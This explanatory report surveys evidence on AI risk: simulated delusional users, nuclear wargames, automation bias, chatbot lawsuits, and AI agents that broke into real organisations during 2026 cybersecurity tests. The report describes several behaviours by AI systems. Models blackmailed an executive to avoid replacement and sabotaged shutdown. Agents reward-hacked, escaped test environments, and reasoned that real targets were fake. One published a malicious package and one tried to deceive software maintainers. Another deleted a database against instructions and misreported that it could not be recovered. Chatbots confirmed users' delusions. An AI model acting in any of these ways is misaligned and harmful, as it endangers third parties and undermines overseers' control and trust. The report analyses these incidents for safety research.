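A chatbot's average effect on paid volunteers may be a poor guide to its effect on someone who is losing touch with reality. Researchers study this without endangering anyone by having language models play vulnerable users. *DelusionEval* (2026) summarises several such tests. Yeung and colleagues found that many models confirmed the simulated user's delusions. Paech, who rated nine kinds of behaviour, found that every model tested reinforced them.

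It is hard to know how well these results apply to real people. *DelusionEval* reports that none of the earlier tests it reviews used real conversations between users and chatbots. Researchers have tried to make simulated users more realistic. For *Lost in Delusion* (2026), two researchers with doctoral training in clinical psychology checked whether simulated messages expressed the intended distress and delusions. *AI Psychosis* (2026) modelled its simulated users on real people's Reddit posts, and each simulated user's language was closer to that of the person it imitated than to other people's. But a simulation can copy someone's style without reacting to a chatbot as that person would. In the Google DeepMind study, Gemini used more manipulative techniques with simulated participants than with real ones, so tests with simulated users may exaggerate how often models misbehave.

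There is little evidence on whether newer models are safer in this respect. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found that GPT-5 still showed sycophancy, a tendency to flatter users and agree with them, but the real chat logs it examined included too few GPT-5 conversations for a comparison with GPT-4o. Better factual accuracy might not be enough. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) models a user who weighs evidence perfectly rationally. Making the chatbot stick to facts reduced the risk that this user would become confident in a false belief, but didn't eliminate it. Similarly, in the conspiracy experiments, GPT-4o could mislead people with accurate claims.

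Reinforcing a delusion is also different from encouraging violence. A chatbot might agree that a user's neighbours are spying on them but refuse to help attack the neighbours. A test that measures the risk of violence would need to simulate users who describe violent plans and record whether the model encourages them, helps them or tries to stop them.

### Simulated international crises

In an international crisis, an AI system could contribute to a catastrophe by influencing only a few officials. In an early experiment, described in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had eight copies of one language model each lead an imaginary nation for 14 turns. Their options ranged from trade agreements to nuclear strikes. All five models tested showed some hard-to-predict escalation, and in rare cases they used nuclear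 weapons. These models, which included GPT-4 and Claude 2, are now several generations old.

Newer models escalated too. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), three models played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, both sides secretly chose an action from a ladder ranging from surrender to full nuclear war. Each model played 14 times, counting a game against itself as two. The table shows how often each model reached each level.

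| Model | Tactical nuclear use or higher | Threat of a strategic strike or higher | Full nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The first column may overstate how often models fired nuclear weapons. The ladder ranks a threat of strategic attack above tactical use, so the column would also count a model that made the threat without firing anything. Both of GPT-5.2's full nuclear wars resulted from the game's random accidents, which pushed its already extreme choices to the top of the ladder. Gemini deliberately chose full nuclear war once, and no other model did.

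GPT-5.2 reached the tactical level in all eight games with a deadline, but in only one of the six without one. No model chose any of the eight options for conceding or surrendering, even when it was losing.

War on the Rocks (2026) objects that simulations like these reveal little about nuclear conflicts controlled by people. The models faced other models, nobody could die, and every game ended with a winner, which may have encouraged them to treat nuclear weapons as a way to win. In Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), Payne accepts that "no one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos" but says the concern is AI's growing role as an adviser.

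In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) tested that role more directly by asking eight models to recommend a course of action in 76 crisis scenarios written by experts. Every model recommended using nuclear weapons in fewer than 2% of its answers, but threatening to use them in 8 to 22%.

These rates look very different from Payne's, even though both studies included GPT-5.2. Part of the gap comes from how the researchers counted. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, and a model with a 2% chance of choosing nuclear use on each turn would do so at least once in about 27% of games that long. Because 27% is still well below the rates in Payne's games, the rival's moves and the deadlines probably also mattered.

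The advice was also inconsistent. Jensen and colleagues put each question to each model five times, changing only the order of the options. All five answers agreed on just 43% of the crisis questions. On 24%, the same model recommended a nuclear threat or strike on some attempts and neither on others. An official who asked only once would not see this inconsistency. The models also recommended nuclear options in 31% of answers when advising North Korea, compared with 10% when advising the United States. Some of this difference may reflect the countries' real policies, so it isn't necessarily bias.

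*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with human players, which neither of these 2026 studies did. It ran a fictional crisis between the United States and China, without nuclear options, with 107 national security experts and with language models. According to Jensen and colleagues' summary, the models could be more aggressive than the experts and changed their choices when details of the scenario changed. The experts, too, knew it was a game, so their choices are an imperfect guide to what they would do in a real crisis.

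Prompts can make models more cautious or more aggressive. In the wargame from *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), a prompt designed to encourage de-escalation cut the average escalation score by 57%. Reducing the randomness of the model's answers cut it by up to 48%. When Jensen and colleagues added sentences saying that the state's survival was in danger and that a strategic nuclear strike was a possible response, recommendations of nuclear options rose by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek and by about 4 points each for GPT and GLM. The other five models showed no significant increase. A briefing in a real crisis might well contain similar statements, and they might be true.

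### Whether people follow bad advice

Bad advice does harm only if it affects what people do. Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on automated systems and discount evidence that they are wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with help from an AI system. Participants were less likely to correct the system's wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort, or when they viewed AI more favourably.

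Experiments on national security decisions suggest that people can also be too sceptical of AI advice. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023) compared people's judgements before and after they saw a recommendation, right or wrong, from an AI system or a human analyst. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the US Military Academy at West Point with the general public. One group switched to a wrong answer on AI advice in 9.0% of cases, and the other in 3.9%. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they accepted wrong advice. The experiment did not measure the opposite kind of automation bias, in which people overlook a danger because the system gives no warning.

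Expertise and motivation seem to help people avoid automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies and none in four others. Several of the nine used online workers who had little knowledge of the task and little reason to check the AI's answers. The evidence of bias was much weaker in studies of experts doing tasks that resembled their real work.

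So experienced officials probably wouldn't follow an AI adviser blindly. But a fast-moving crisis makes it harder to check advice, and people in the data-labelling experiment made fewer corrections when correcting took more effort. An adviser can also influence a decision without anyone following its recommendation, for example by putting a nuclear threat on the list of options. Jensen and colleagues call for experiments on how people and models work together, to test whether a model's tendencies change the final decision.

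## AI agents that exceeded their instructions in tests and in real systems

AI agents can do harm without a person acting on their advice, because they take actions themselves. In 2026, agents from several leading AI companies broke into the computers of real organisations during security tests that the agents' developers thought were sealed off from the internet. The known damage was small, but the incidents are the best evidence so far of what capable agents do when a barrier that people rely on turns out to be missing.

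### What agents can do now

The usual measure of an agent's ability to work alone is its time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page that the evaluation organisation METR keeps up to date, defines this as the length of task at which an agent should succeed with a given reliability. The length is the time a human expert needs. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains how METR estimates it. METR times people on a set of mostly software tasks, runs each model about eight times on every task, and fits a curve that can be written as

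chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)<sup>k</sup>)

where t is the time a person needs, h is the model's 50% horizon and k sets how quickly success falls off on longer tasks. When t equals h, the chance is one half. Horizons at higher reliability are shorter. If k were 1, for example, a model with a 50% horizon of 27 hours would have an 80% horizon of less than seven.

The best 50% horizon was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026 it was up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks, according to Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). They found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, which would be a tenfold increase in a year.

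These results make the February 2026 *International AI Safety Report* out of date on long autonomous operation, which it described as not yet feasible. A time horizon doesn't directly show how long an agent can keep working, because an agent may need much less time for a task that takes a person 27 hours. The break-ins are more direct evidence, since the Claude models involved worked for 10 to 34 hours without anyone guiding them.

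Agents do much worse on everyday work than on METR's tasks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons estimated from benchmark scores with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% reliability, the estimates were 33 times as long as the horizon in OpenAI's work and 41 times as long as in Google's. This gap is a serious problem for anyone using the trend to predict when AI will automate research. It offers less reassurance about loss of control, because an agent can do a lot of damage while failing at a task.

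### Can models copy themselves?

A model that copied itself to machines its developer didn't control would be much harder to switch off. To copy itself, it would have to obtain money or computing power, get hold of its own weights (the numbers that store what it learned in training), install itself on new machines and stay running there. In April 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) released RepliBench, which tests these steps separately. Given ten attempts at a task, the best model at the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding in 15 of 20 groups of tasks, but in only nine when AISI used the hardest versions. Models had trouble passing identity checks and keeping copies running for long. By the end of 2025, AISI was reporting success rates of about 60% on its self-replication tests, up from 5% in 2023.

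Completing any one step is easier than completing them all in a row. If there were four steps and a model had an independent 60% chance at each, it would complete all four 13% of the time. But a model that can keep retrying a failed step will do better.

One of the 2026 incidents provides newer evidence about AI agents obtaining resources. Claude Mythos 5 needed an online account, which required an email address, and getting the email address seemed to require a phone number. The model looked for money to pay for a phone number and found none, but it obtained the account anyway after hundreds more actions. None of the Claude models in these incidents copied itself or tried to.

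### How readily models misbehave in the laboratory

Researchers have mainly tested three kinds of misbehaviour. The most common is reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in the grading instead of doing the task properly. In 2025, METR tested OpenAI's o3 and found reward hacking in 39 of 128 runs on one set of research tasks (30%) but in only 8 of 1,087 runs on a broader set of software tasks (0.7%). The model could see the scoring code in the first set, which probably explains much of the difference. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) records that automated monitoring also caught GPT-5 cheating many times.

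Other tests give a model a goal and then make a harmful act the easiest way to protect that goal. In Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* study (2025), models managed email for a fictional company. The emails showed that an executive was about to replace the model and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash tried to blackmail the executive in 96% of runs, and GPT-4.1 did so in 80%.

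Models sometimes resist shutdown too. Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, had models solve maths problems on a computer that was due to shut down before they finished. In 2025, the model o3 sabotaged the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs. When researchers added an instruction to allow the shutdown, o3 still sabotaged it in seven runs. Some experiments have also found models evading human oversight.

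These scenarios can be criticised as contrived. The blackmail scenario presented the model with the threat, the secret and the opportunity, and left it few other options. Claude Opus 4 attempted blackmail in 55% of the runs in which it said the situation was real, but in only 7% of those in which it said it was being tested, so the rates depend partly on how a model interprets the scenario. Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at AISI compared this kind of research to 1970s research on ape language, which they thought had relied too much on striking anecdotes, with too few proper controls.

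Researchers at Google DeepMind questioned the shutdown tests because the models had two conflicting instructions, to finish the problems and to accept the shutdown. When the researchers made clear that the shutdown took priority, the resistance disappeared. Palisade later found that some models, notably Grok 4, still interfered after being explicitly told not to. The disagreement is about motive, which may not matter much to anyone trying to stop an agent, because an agent that disables its off switch keeps running even if it only misread its priorities.

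All of these models are now more than a year old, so the rates are weak evidence of how current models behave. But behaviour found in the tests later appeared outside the laboratory.

### The break-ins of 2026

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Fortune (2026) reports that the models were trying to cheat on a cybersecurity benchmark, which makes this a case of reward hacking with a real victim. They had also been using an internal message board to help one another without OpenAI's knowledge. Willison (2026), a programmer who keeps a log of such incidents, says the intrusion lasted five days.

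Anthropic then searched its own records, and *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes what it found. The company had set its models "capture-the-flag" exercises, in which a player breaks into a fictional organisation's computers to find a hidden piece of text. The models were told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but not which systems were off limits. Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that built the exercises, had misunderstood each other, and the machines were actually online. Nobody had checked every connection beforehand, and nobody was watching the runs live.

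Google's Gemini escaped the test environment in much the same way during a test that Irregular ran in May. The Straits Times' *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (2026) quotes Google as saying that the model mistook the three websites it entered for part of the exercise. The table compares the Gemini case with the three that Anthropic disclosed first.

| Model | What it entered | Known harm | What it did about signs that the target was real |
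|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | A company with the same name as the fictional target | Took login details and several hundred rows of live data, and deleted some records | Recognised that the company was real and continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | A public software library, then a security company's database | Published a malicious package that 15 outside systems installed | Called the internet simulated and continued until the session timed out |
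| Anthropic internal research model | An unrelated company, after scanning about 9,000 possible targets | Broke into one application | Stopped when it concluded that the target was real |
| Gemini | Three companies | Kerns (2026), in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*, reports that it took no information | Stopped each time, according to Google |

Anthropic later found a fourth case, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abandon its task.

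In August, Meta confirmed that one of its models had broken into another company, again after a configuration error by Irregular. Accounts of the damage differ. Reuters' *Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 AI model hacked another company during cybersecurity testing* cites a report by The Information that the model changed the company's internal systems. Meta said the model did not escape a secure environment or carry out a sophisticated attack, and promised a full retrospective.

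Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) distinguishes the Anthropic and Meta models, which used access that people had left open, from OpenAI's models, which found a previously unknown flaw and used it to get out. The OpenAI case is therefore stronger evidence about models' ability to break through a barrier, while the other cases are better evidence about how models behave when there isn't one.

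The number of companies involved also makes these incidents look more independent than they are. Irregular's faulty test environments were involved in the break-ins at Anthropic, Meta and Google, and in a separate case at OpenAI. The industry therefore relies on a few shared suppliers even for its safety tests.

Anthropic missed the intrusions for months, and the two organisations it had reached by the end of July had not noticed them either. People could have stopped any of these runs at once, but the sensing part of the control loop had failed, so nobody knew they needed to.

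### Operational failure or misalignment?

In July, Anthropic described its three incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. The models had been told that nothing around them was real, and arguably had good reason to believe it. In September, after a longer investigation, Anthropic withdrew that judgement in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. It instead attributed the behaviour to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and to recklessness in pursuing a task.

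Anthropic was most concerned about Mythos 5. Early in the run, the model wrote that publishing its package on the real internet would be a real attack and "NOT okay", but it then reasoned its way to the conclusion that the internet was fake. Anthropic tested this conclusion by showing fresh copies of Mythos 5 the outputs the model had received, one at a time. The copies judged that 79% came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly stated this for only about 1% of its actions.

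The researchers also edited the record of the run and restarted the model from just before it committed to the plan. When they added signs that the internet was real, the share of reruns in which the model acknowledged that it might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the test environment stayed at about 45%. Adding a line that explicitly said the host was live on the public internet stopped the original plan every time, although in 22% of reruns the model looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

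Reminders quickly lost their effect. The model stopped 90% of the time when a message restating the limits of the task was the last thing it had read, but only 40% of the time when the message came three steps earlier. The original run lasted for nearly 1,900 actions, so a rule stated only at the beginning would have been a weak safeguard, while a closed network connection would have stayed effective throughout.

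Some results are more encouraging. Anthropic found no sign that the models had goals of their own, worked with other agents or tried to hide what they had done. When it rebuilt parts of the scenario as a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. But the newer models did so only after stating, correctly this time, that the environment was simulated, so the test doesn't measure how often they would attack a real target. The internal research model's decision to stop looks less impressive than it did in July, because it kept attacking in most reruns.

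The models were told to hack, but that can't fully explain what they did. Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* reports the view that neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's incidents would have happened without prompting. That is true, and Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody asks for a cyberattack and the released models have extra safeguards. But Opus 4.7 and Gemini were both told to break into something, and only Gemini stopped after both identified their target as a real company.

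The harm seems to me to have come from both an operational failure and misalignment, since either a closed connection or a more careful model would have prevented it. This fits the view in the *International AI Safety Report* that loss of control requires capability, propensity and opportunity.

Anthropic was investigating its own products and relied heavily on language models to grade the results. It has signed an agreement giving METR access to transcripts and staff for an independent investigation. That should be a stronger check than an earlier review of the company's broader risk report. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the report itself, and Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication, although it made no redactions.

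### When the internet connection is deliberate

AISI had an incident of its own in late July 2026, after deliberately giving agents internet access for two cybersecurity challenges with the developers' cyber safeguards switched off. It reported that in 19 of 122 attempts (16%), an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet. Most of the reported cases involved Mythos 5. In the worst case, the agent tried to deceive the maintainers of a real software project into accepting harmful code. The attempt failed after someone recognised the code as malware and warned them.

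In this incident, the agent acted on its own until it needed a person's approval to go further. It then tried to manipulate that person, as in the attempts at persuasion described in the previous section. AISI knew of no real-world harm.

Anthropic's first search covered 141,006 runs and found six in which a model broke into a real organisation, or about one in 23,500. This figure is very different from AISI's, but the two don't conflict because they measure different things. AISI gave its agents internet access on purpose and counted any unsanctioned action online, including failed attempts. Anthropic counted only successful break-ins, in runs where it believed a model could have obtained internet access, whether or not the model ever used it. Anthropic's later search covered 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found only the same four incidents. That makes the behaviour look even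 rarer, but we learn nothing more from it about how models act when they get the chance.

### A deleted database and a week of outages

In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a live database during ordinary use, despite an explicit instruction to change nothing. The software investor Jason Lemkin was using the agent to build an application. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. The agent wrongly told Lemkin that the data could not be restored, and he restored it himself. Replit's chief executive apologised, and the company began separating the databases that agents use for development from the ones that customers depend on.

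Nobody had asked this agent to attack anything, so the sceptics' objection to the break-ins doesn't apply here. The cause was a permission the agent didn't need. Only an instruction in the prompt protected the database, and it failed, as Anthropic's reminders later did.

In November 2026, many people suspected AI of causing a much larger set of disruptions. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) describes a worldwide failure of Microsoft's email and office software on the 11th, and a network fault on the 13th that grounded flights across the United States for more than four hours. JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the National Security Agency had problems over the following days. The government and the companies said they had no evidence of a cyberattack or of a link between the outages.

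No investigation has found that an AI system caused any of them. Microsoft ruled out AI and agents, and blamed a hidden defect in a network fix. The other organisations mostly described software bugs, updates or maintenance, without addressing AI directly. At least one case had an indirect connection to AI. AI tools had found serious flaws in PHP, a programming language used by much of the web, and the director of national intelligence said the rush to fix them had knocked the NSA's network offline.

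A routine software change can do great damage. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled millions of Windows computers, and one estimate aimed at insurers put the losses of large US companies at $5.4 billion. No AI agent caused the failure, but companies are increasingly letting agents write and release software. An agent that made the same mistake would have caused a billion-dollar loss without hostile intent or unusual ability.

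### What incident databases count

Several organisations keep lists of AI incidents. Two of these, the AI Incident Database and a monitor run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), depend mostly on what journalists publish, so they may not show trends in the incidents themselves. People submit reports to the database, and its editors group those that describe the same event. The OECD monitor gathers news stories automatically and uses AI to summarise them and to classify each event as an incident, where harm occurred, or a hazard, where it could have.

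The OECD monitor lists the Meta break-in at least twice. OECD's *Meta AI Model Causes Security Breach During Testing* (2026) reports no damage. OECD's *Meta AI Model Exploits Security Flaw and Invades External Systems During Testing* (2026), apparently about the same event, reports that the model altered another company's systems and harmed property. Someone counting entries would count the event twice, and whether they counted it as harmful would depend on which entry they read.

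Many incidents never reach the press. Google knew about the Gemini break-ins in July but, as Willison notes, disclosed them only in September, after the *Wall Street Journal* contacted the company. Google had decided that they didn't warrant disclosure because they did no harm. That rule is reasonable for a company worried about needless alarm, but it would leave unreported the near misses that safety engineers learn most from.

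Publication dates can also be misleading. OpenAI's disclosure prompted other companies to search their records, which led to many reports between July and September. Some of the events they described had taken place in January, April and May. A chart of incidents by publication date would show a sudden rise in late summer, largely because companies had started looking.

Even a complete list of incidents would not show how often agents' tasks end in one. If reported incidents doubled in a year while the number of tasks people gave to agents tripled, each task would have become a third less likely to end in an incident, though total harm could still be rising. Researchers can't separate these trends using incident databases, because companies rarely publish how many tasks their agents perform, or with what permissions. The databases also seldom record searches that find nothing, which are as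 necessary for estimating a rate as reports of break-ins. For example, METR (2026) reported that an initial scan of its own evaluations had turned up no evidence of agents hacking outsiders.

A database can show that something is possible and describe how it happened, but so far it is almost useless for estimating the chance of a catastrophe.

### How serious the incidents were

Apollo Research's scale runs from deviations through bounded to strict loss of control. All of these incidents are deviations, including the deleted database, the intrusion at Hugging Face, AISI's case and the break-ins by the Claude, Gemini and Meta models. No published damage estimate comes near the $1.4 billion threshold, and the operators could end the runs whenever they chose. None of the incidents would count as loss of control under the strict wording of the *International AI Safety Report*. The November outages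 don't belong on the scale, because no AI system is known to have been out of control.

The incidents look less alike if we consider persistence separately from cost, which the scale doesn't do. Lemkin found out about his database almost immediately. OpenAI's agents were inside Hugging Face for days. The January break-in by Claude Opus 4.6 went unnoticed until August, long after the run had ended.

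Luck also limited some of the harm. Mythos 5 published its malicious package publicly, and for about an hour any programmer who installed it would have run its code. Anthropic believes that all 15 systems that installed it belonged to security companies, which download new packages to check them.

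## Case reports and usage data on people led towards harm by chatbots

Some people who killed themselves or attacked others had first spent weeks confiding in a chatbot, and chatbot companies face a growing number of lawsuits over such cases. The persuasion trials described earlier were too small to detect such a rare effect, so the evidence must come from courts, clinics and the companies' own usage data. These sources cover real people and serious harm, but they rarely allow comparison with similar people who didn't use a chatbot.

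### The Windsor Castle intruder

On Christmas Day 2021, a police officer stopped Jaswant Singh Chail, aged 19, in the private grounds of Windsor Castle. Chail was armed and said he had come to kill Queen Elizabeth II. For the previous three weeks he had been confiding in "Sarai", a companion he had created on the chatbot app Replika. When a court sentenced him to nine years in prison, Fortune (2023) wrote that a chatbot "girlfriend" had encouraged him to kill the Queen.

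Hilliard (2023), in *Sentencing Remarks of Mr Justice Hilliard*, found that Chail had the idea for the attack early in 2021, before he became psychotic. He bought his weapon in November and joined Replika only on 2 December. The chatbot told Chail that it didn't think he was delusional, and it reassured him when he asked about acting earlier than planned. But it also told him that his purpose was to live, and Hilliard accepted that Chail abandoned the attack when he remembered this.

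Hilliard heard six days of psychiatric evidence. Two doctors who had treated Chail believed he was psychotic at the time, but the prosecution's expert did not. One of the treating doctors thought loneliness and depression had made Chail particularly vulnerable to the chatbot's apparent encouragement. The prosecution's expert agreed that its supportive replies may have reinforced his intentions. The chatbot may have made Chail more determined, and it probably also helped to stop him, but it didn't give him the idea. Replika's developer was not a party to the case.

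### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025 after confiding in ChatGPT for months. His parents sued OpenAI that August. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from telling them. According to Fortune (2025), they also claim that OpenAI's systems detected how serious the conversations were but let them continue, because the company put engagement ahead of safety. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports their further allegation that OpenAI could block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to block conversations about self-harm in the same way.

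OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. In a court filing described in Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), OpenAI said that ChatGPT directed Raine to crisis services or trusted people more than 100 times, and that he had told the chatbot he had suicidal thoughts for several years before he first used it. *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (OpenAI, 2025) says the complaint quoted only selected parts of his chats. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, called the filing disturbing and accused OpenAI of trying to "find fault in everyone else".

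Neither of OpenAI's main points rules out ChatGPT playing a causal role. A chatbot can recommend a helpline 100 times and still do harm in its other messages. Raine's earlier suicidal thoughts make it more plausible that he would have died anyway, but people with such thoughts are also those a chatbot could most easily push further towards suicide. The transcripts are unusually good evidence because they record what both sides wrote, but we can't tell from them what he would have done without ChatGPT.

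### Killings and later lawsuits

In August 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former technology worker, killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. ChatGPT had allegedly validated his belief that she was spying on him (The Answer San Diego, *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*). Adams's estate is suing OpenAI over her killing, and Soelberg's estate is suing the company over his suicide. In April 2026, a federal judge refused to pause the Soelberg estate's case while a state court heard the Adams estate's case (Daily Journal, 2026).

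Lawsuits also followed a mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. One alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the attack. OpenAI says it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. A survivor, Reese Gourley, filed another suit in August 2026, as Cross (2026) reported in *Survivor of FSU shooting files lawsuit against Open AI*.

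The Canadian province of British Columbia sued OpenAI in September 2026 over a deadly school shooting in the town of Tumbler Ridge. Its central claim, according to Moon (2026) in *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*, is that OpenAI failed to notify the authorities. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026) reports that OpenAI had allegedly flagged the attacker's conversations without warning the police. If the allegation is right, the control loop failed at the intervention stage, after sensing had worked. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has apologised publicly, but the province says the company never delivered the reforms it promised.

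Most of the other cases concern suicide or delusions. In October 2024, Megan Garcia brought the first wrongful-death suit against an AI company in the United States, over the death of her 14-year-old son, who had used the companion app Character.AI. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided what caused his death. A Canadian mother brought a similar suit against OpenAI in June 2026 (The Straits Times, *Mother sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT encouraged daughter's suicide*, 2026). Her suit blames ChatGPT's design, according to CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide*. Tech Justice Law (2026), an organisation that represents many of the plaintiffs, announced further suits in October, including one over the death of a 15-year-old.

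The courts are still a long way from resolving these claims. San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) grouped 12 California cases in February, including those of the Raine family and Adams's estate. Six months later, the judge was still appointing the plaintiffs' lead lawyers, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). In *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), OpenAI asks people to reserve judgment, saying that initial filings often leave out relevant circumstances.

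The number of lawsuits is a poor measure of the number of people harmed. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes eight suits that state attorneys general filed on a single day in October. These suits share lawyers and long identical passages, so they are closer to one set of allegations than eight independent ones. They mainly accuse OpenAI of claiming its products were safe when they were harmful. The states might be able to prove that without showing that ChatGPT caused any particular death.

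### What clinicians have found

In 2023, before most of these cases, the Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard suggested that chatbots might trigger delusions in people prone to psychosis, partly because talking to one feels so much like talking to a person.

The clinical evidence since then is still limited. Joseph Pierre and colleagues at the University of California, San Francisco, described a 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis who came to believe she could communicate with her dead brother through a chatbot. She had gone without sleep and was taking a prescribed stimulant, either of which could have contributed. She recovered with treatment but later relapsed.

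Østergaard and colleagues later searched the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients in Denmark. They found 38 whose notes suggested that chatbot use had harmed them, most often by making delusions worse. This is probably an undercount, because a doctor would have had to learn of the chatbot use and write it down. But everyone in the sample was already a psychiatric patient, so the study can't show whether chatbots make healthy people ill.

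Researchers and plaintiffs' lawyers have proposed much the same three mechanisms for how chatbots might lead people towards harm. The first is agreement, where a person mentions a suspicion, the chatbot confirms it, and the person returns with a larger one. The second is conversation length. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations, though that October it said its latest models had stayed over 95% reliable on a set of difficult ones. The third is memory, which could carry a delusion from one conversation into the next. Memory has the least evidence because most studies look at one conversation at a time.

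Some psychiatrists doubt that "AI psychosis" is a new disorder. James MacCabe of King's College London has pointed out that the reported cases mostly involve delusions, without the hallucinations and disorganised thinking that often occur in psychotic illness. People have also long built delusions around the technology of their day. Chail, for example, heard voices in radio static as well as talking to Sarai. But unlike a radio, a chatbot replies to the user, and its replies can develop the delusion. Chatbots could therefore make an existing illness much more dangerous even if they don't cause a new one.

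### How many people show signs of distress

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated the percentage of ChatGPT users who show signs of serious distress. ChatGPT then had about 800 million weekly users, according to Raicu, who directs an internet ethics programme at Santa Clara University. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* put the number at 1.2 billion in September 2026. The company's February 2026 update on mental health gave no new percentages, so the table applies those from October 2025 to the September 2026 total.

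| Sign in a week's conversations | Share of users | Number among 1.2 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 840,000 |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.8 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.8 million |

The rows overlap, so adding them would count some people twice. They may also include many false alarms. Suppose that 30 users in every 100,000 really showed signs of psychosis or mania, and that a detector caught 27 of them but wrongly flagged 0.05% of everyone else. It would flag 77 people, close to OpenAI's estimate, and about two-thirds of them would be flagged wrongly. OpenAI acknowledges this problem, and even the clinicians who judged ChatGPT's replies for the company agreed with one another only 71 to 77% of the time. Such errors and disagreements are one reason it would be difficult to tell the police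 or a doctor about every alarming conversation.

The table counts people in distress, whether or not ChatGPT harmed them. To estimate harm, one would also need to know how often it responded badly. OpenAI reported that an update to GPT-5 had cut inadequate responses in real use by 65 to 80%, but it didn't publish the rate before or after, so outsiders can't tell whether the remaining failures affected hundreds of people or hundreds of thousands.

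### Conversations that distort users' judgement

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked at what the chatbot did as well as how the user felt. The four researchers, two of them from Anthropic, used AI models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. In 0.076% of them, or about one in 1,300, Claude showed severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, for example by confirming a delusion. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 such conversations daily.

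They also found signs that some users had adopted a distorted belief and, often, had acted on it. These signs appeared in 0.048% of conversations, or about 720 in the sample. Users ended relationships, moved home or confronted people they thought were conspiring against them. Most still held the belief when the conversation ended. The team considers the 0.048% figure a lower bound, because users may act later without telling Claude.

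Claude most commonly reinforced false beliefs by flattering users and agreeing with what they already thought, and seldom invented the beliefs itself. Most of these conversations escalated. In some, Claude used words such as "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN" about supposed plots involving relatives, colleagues or intelligence services. In a separate group of conversations, it acted as a moral judge, and users cited its verdicts to justify increasingly aggressive actions against neighbours, relatives and institutions.

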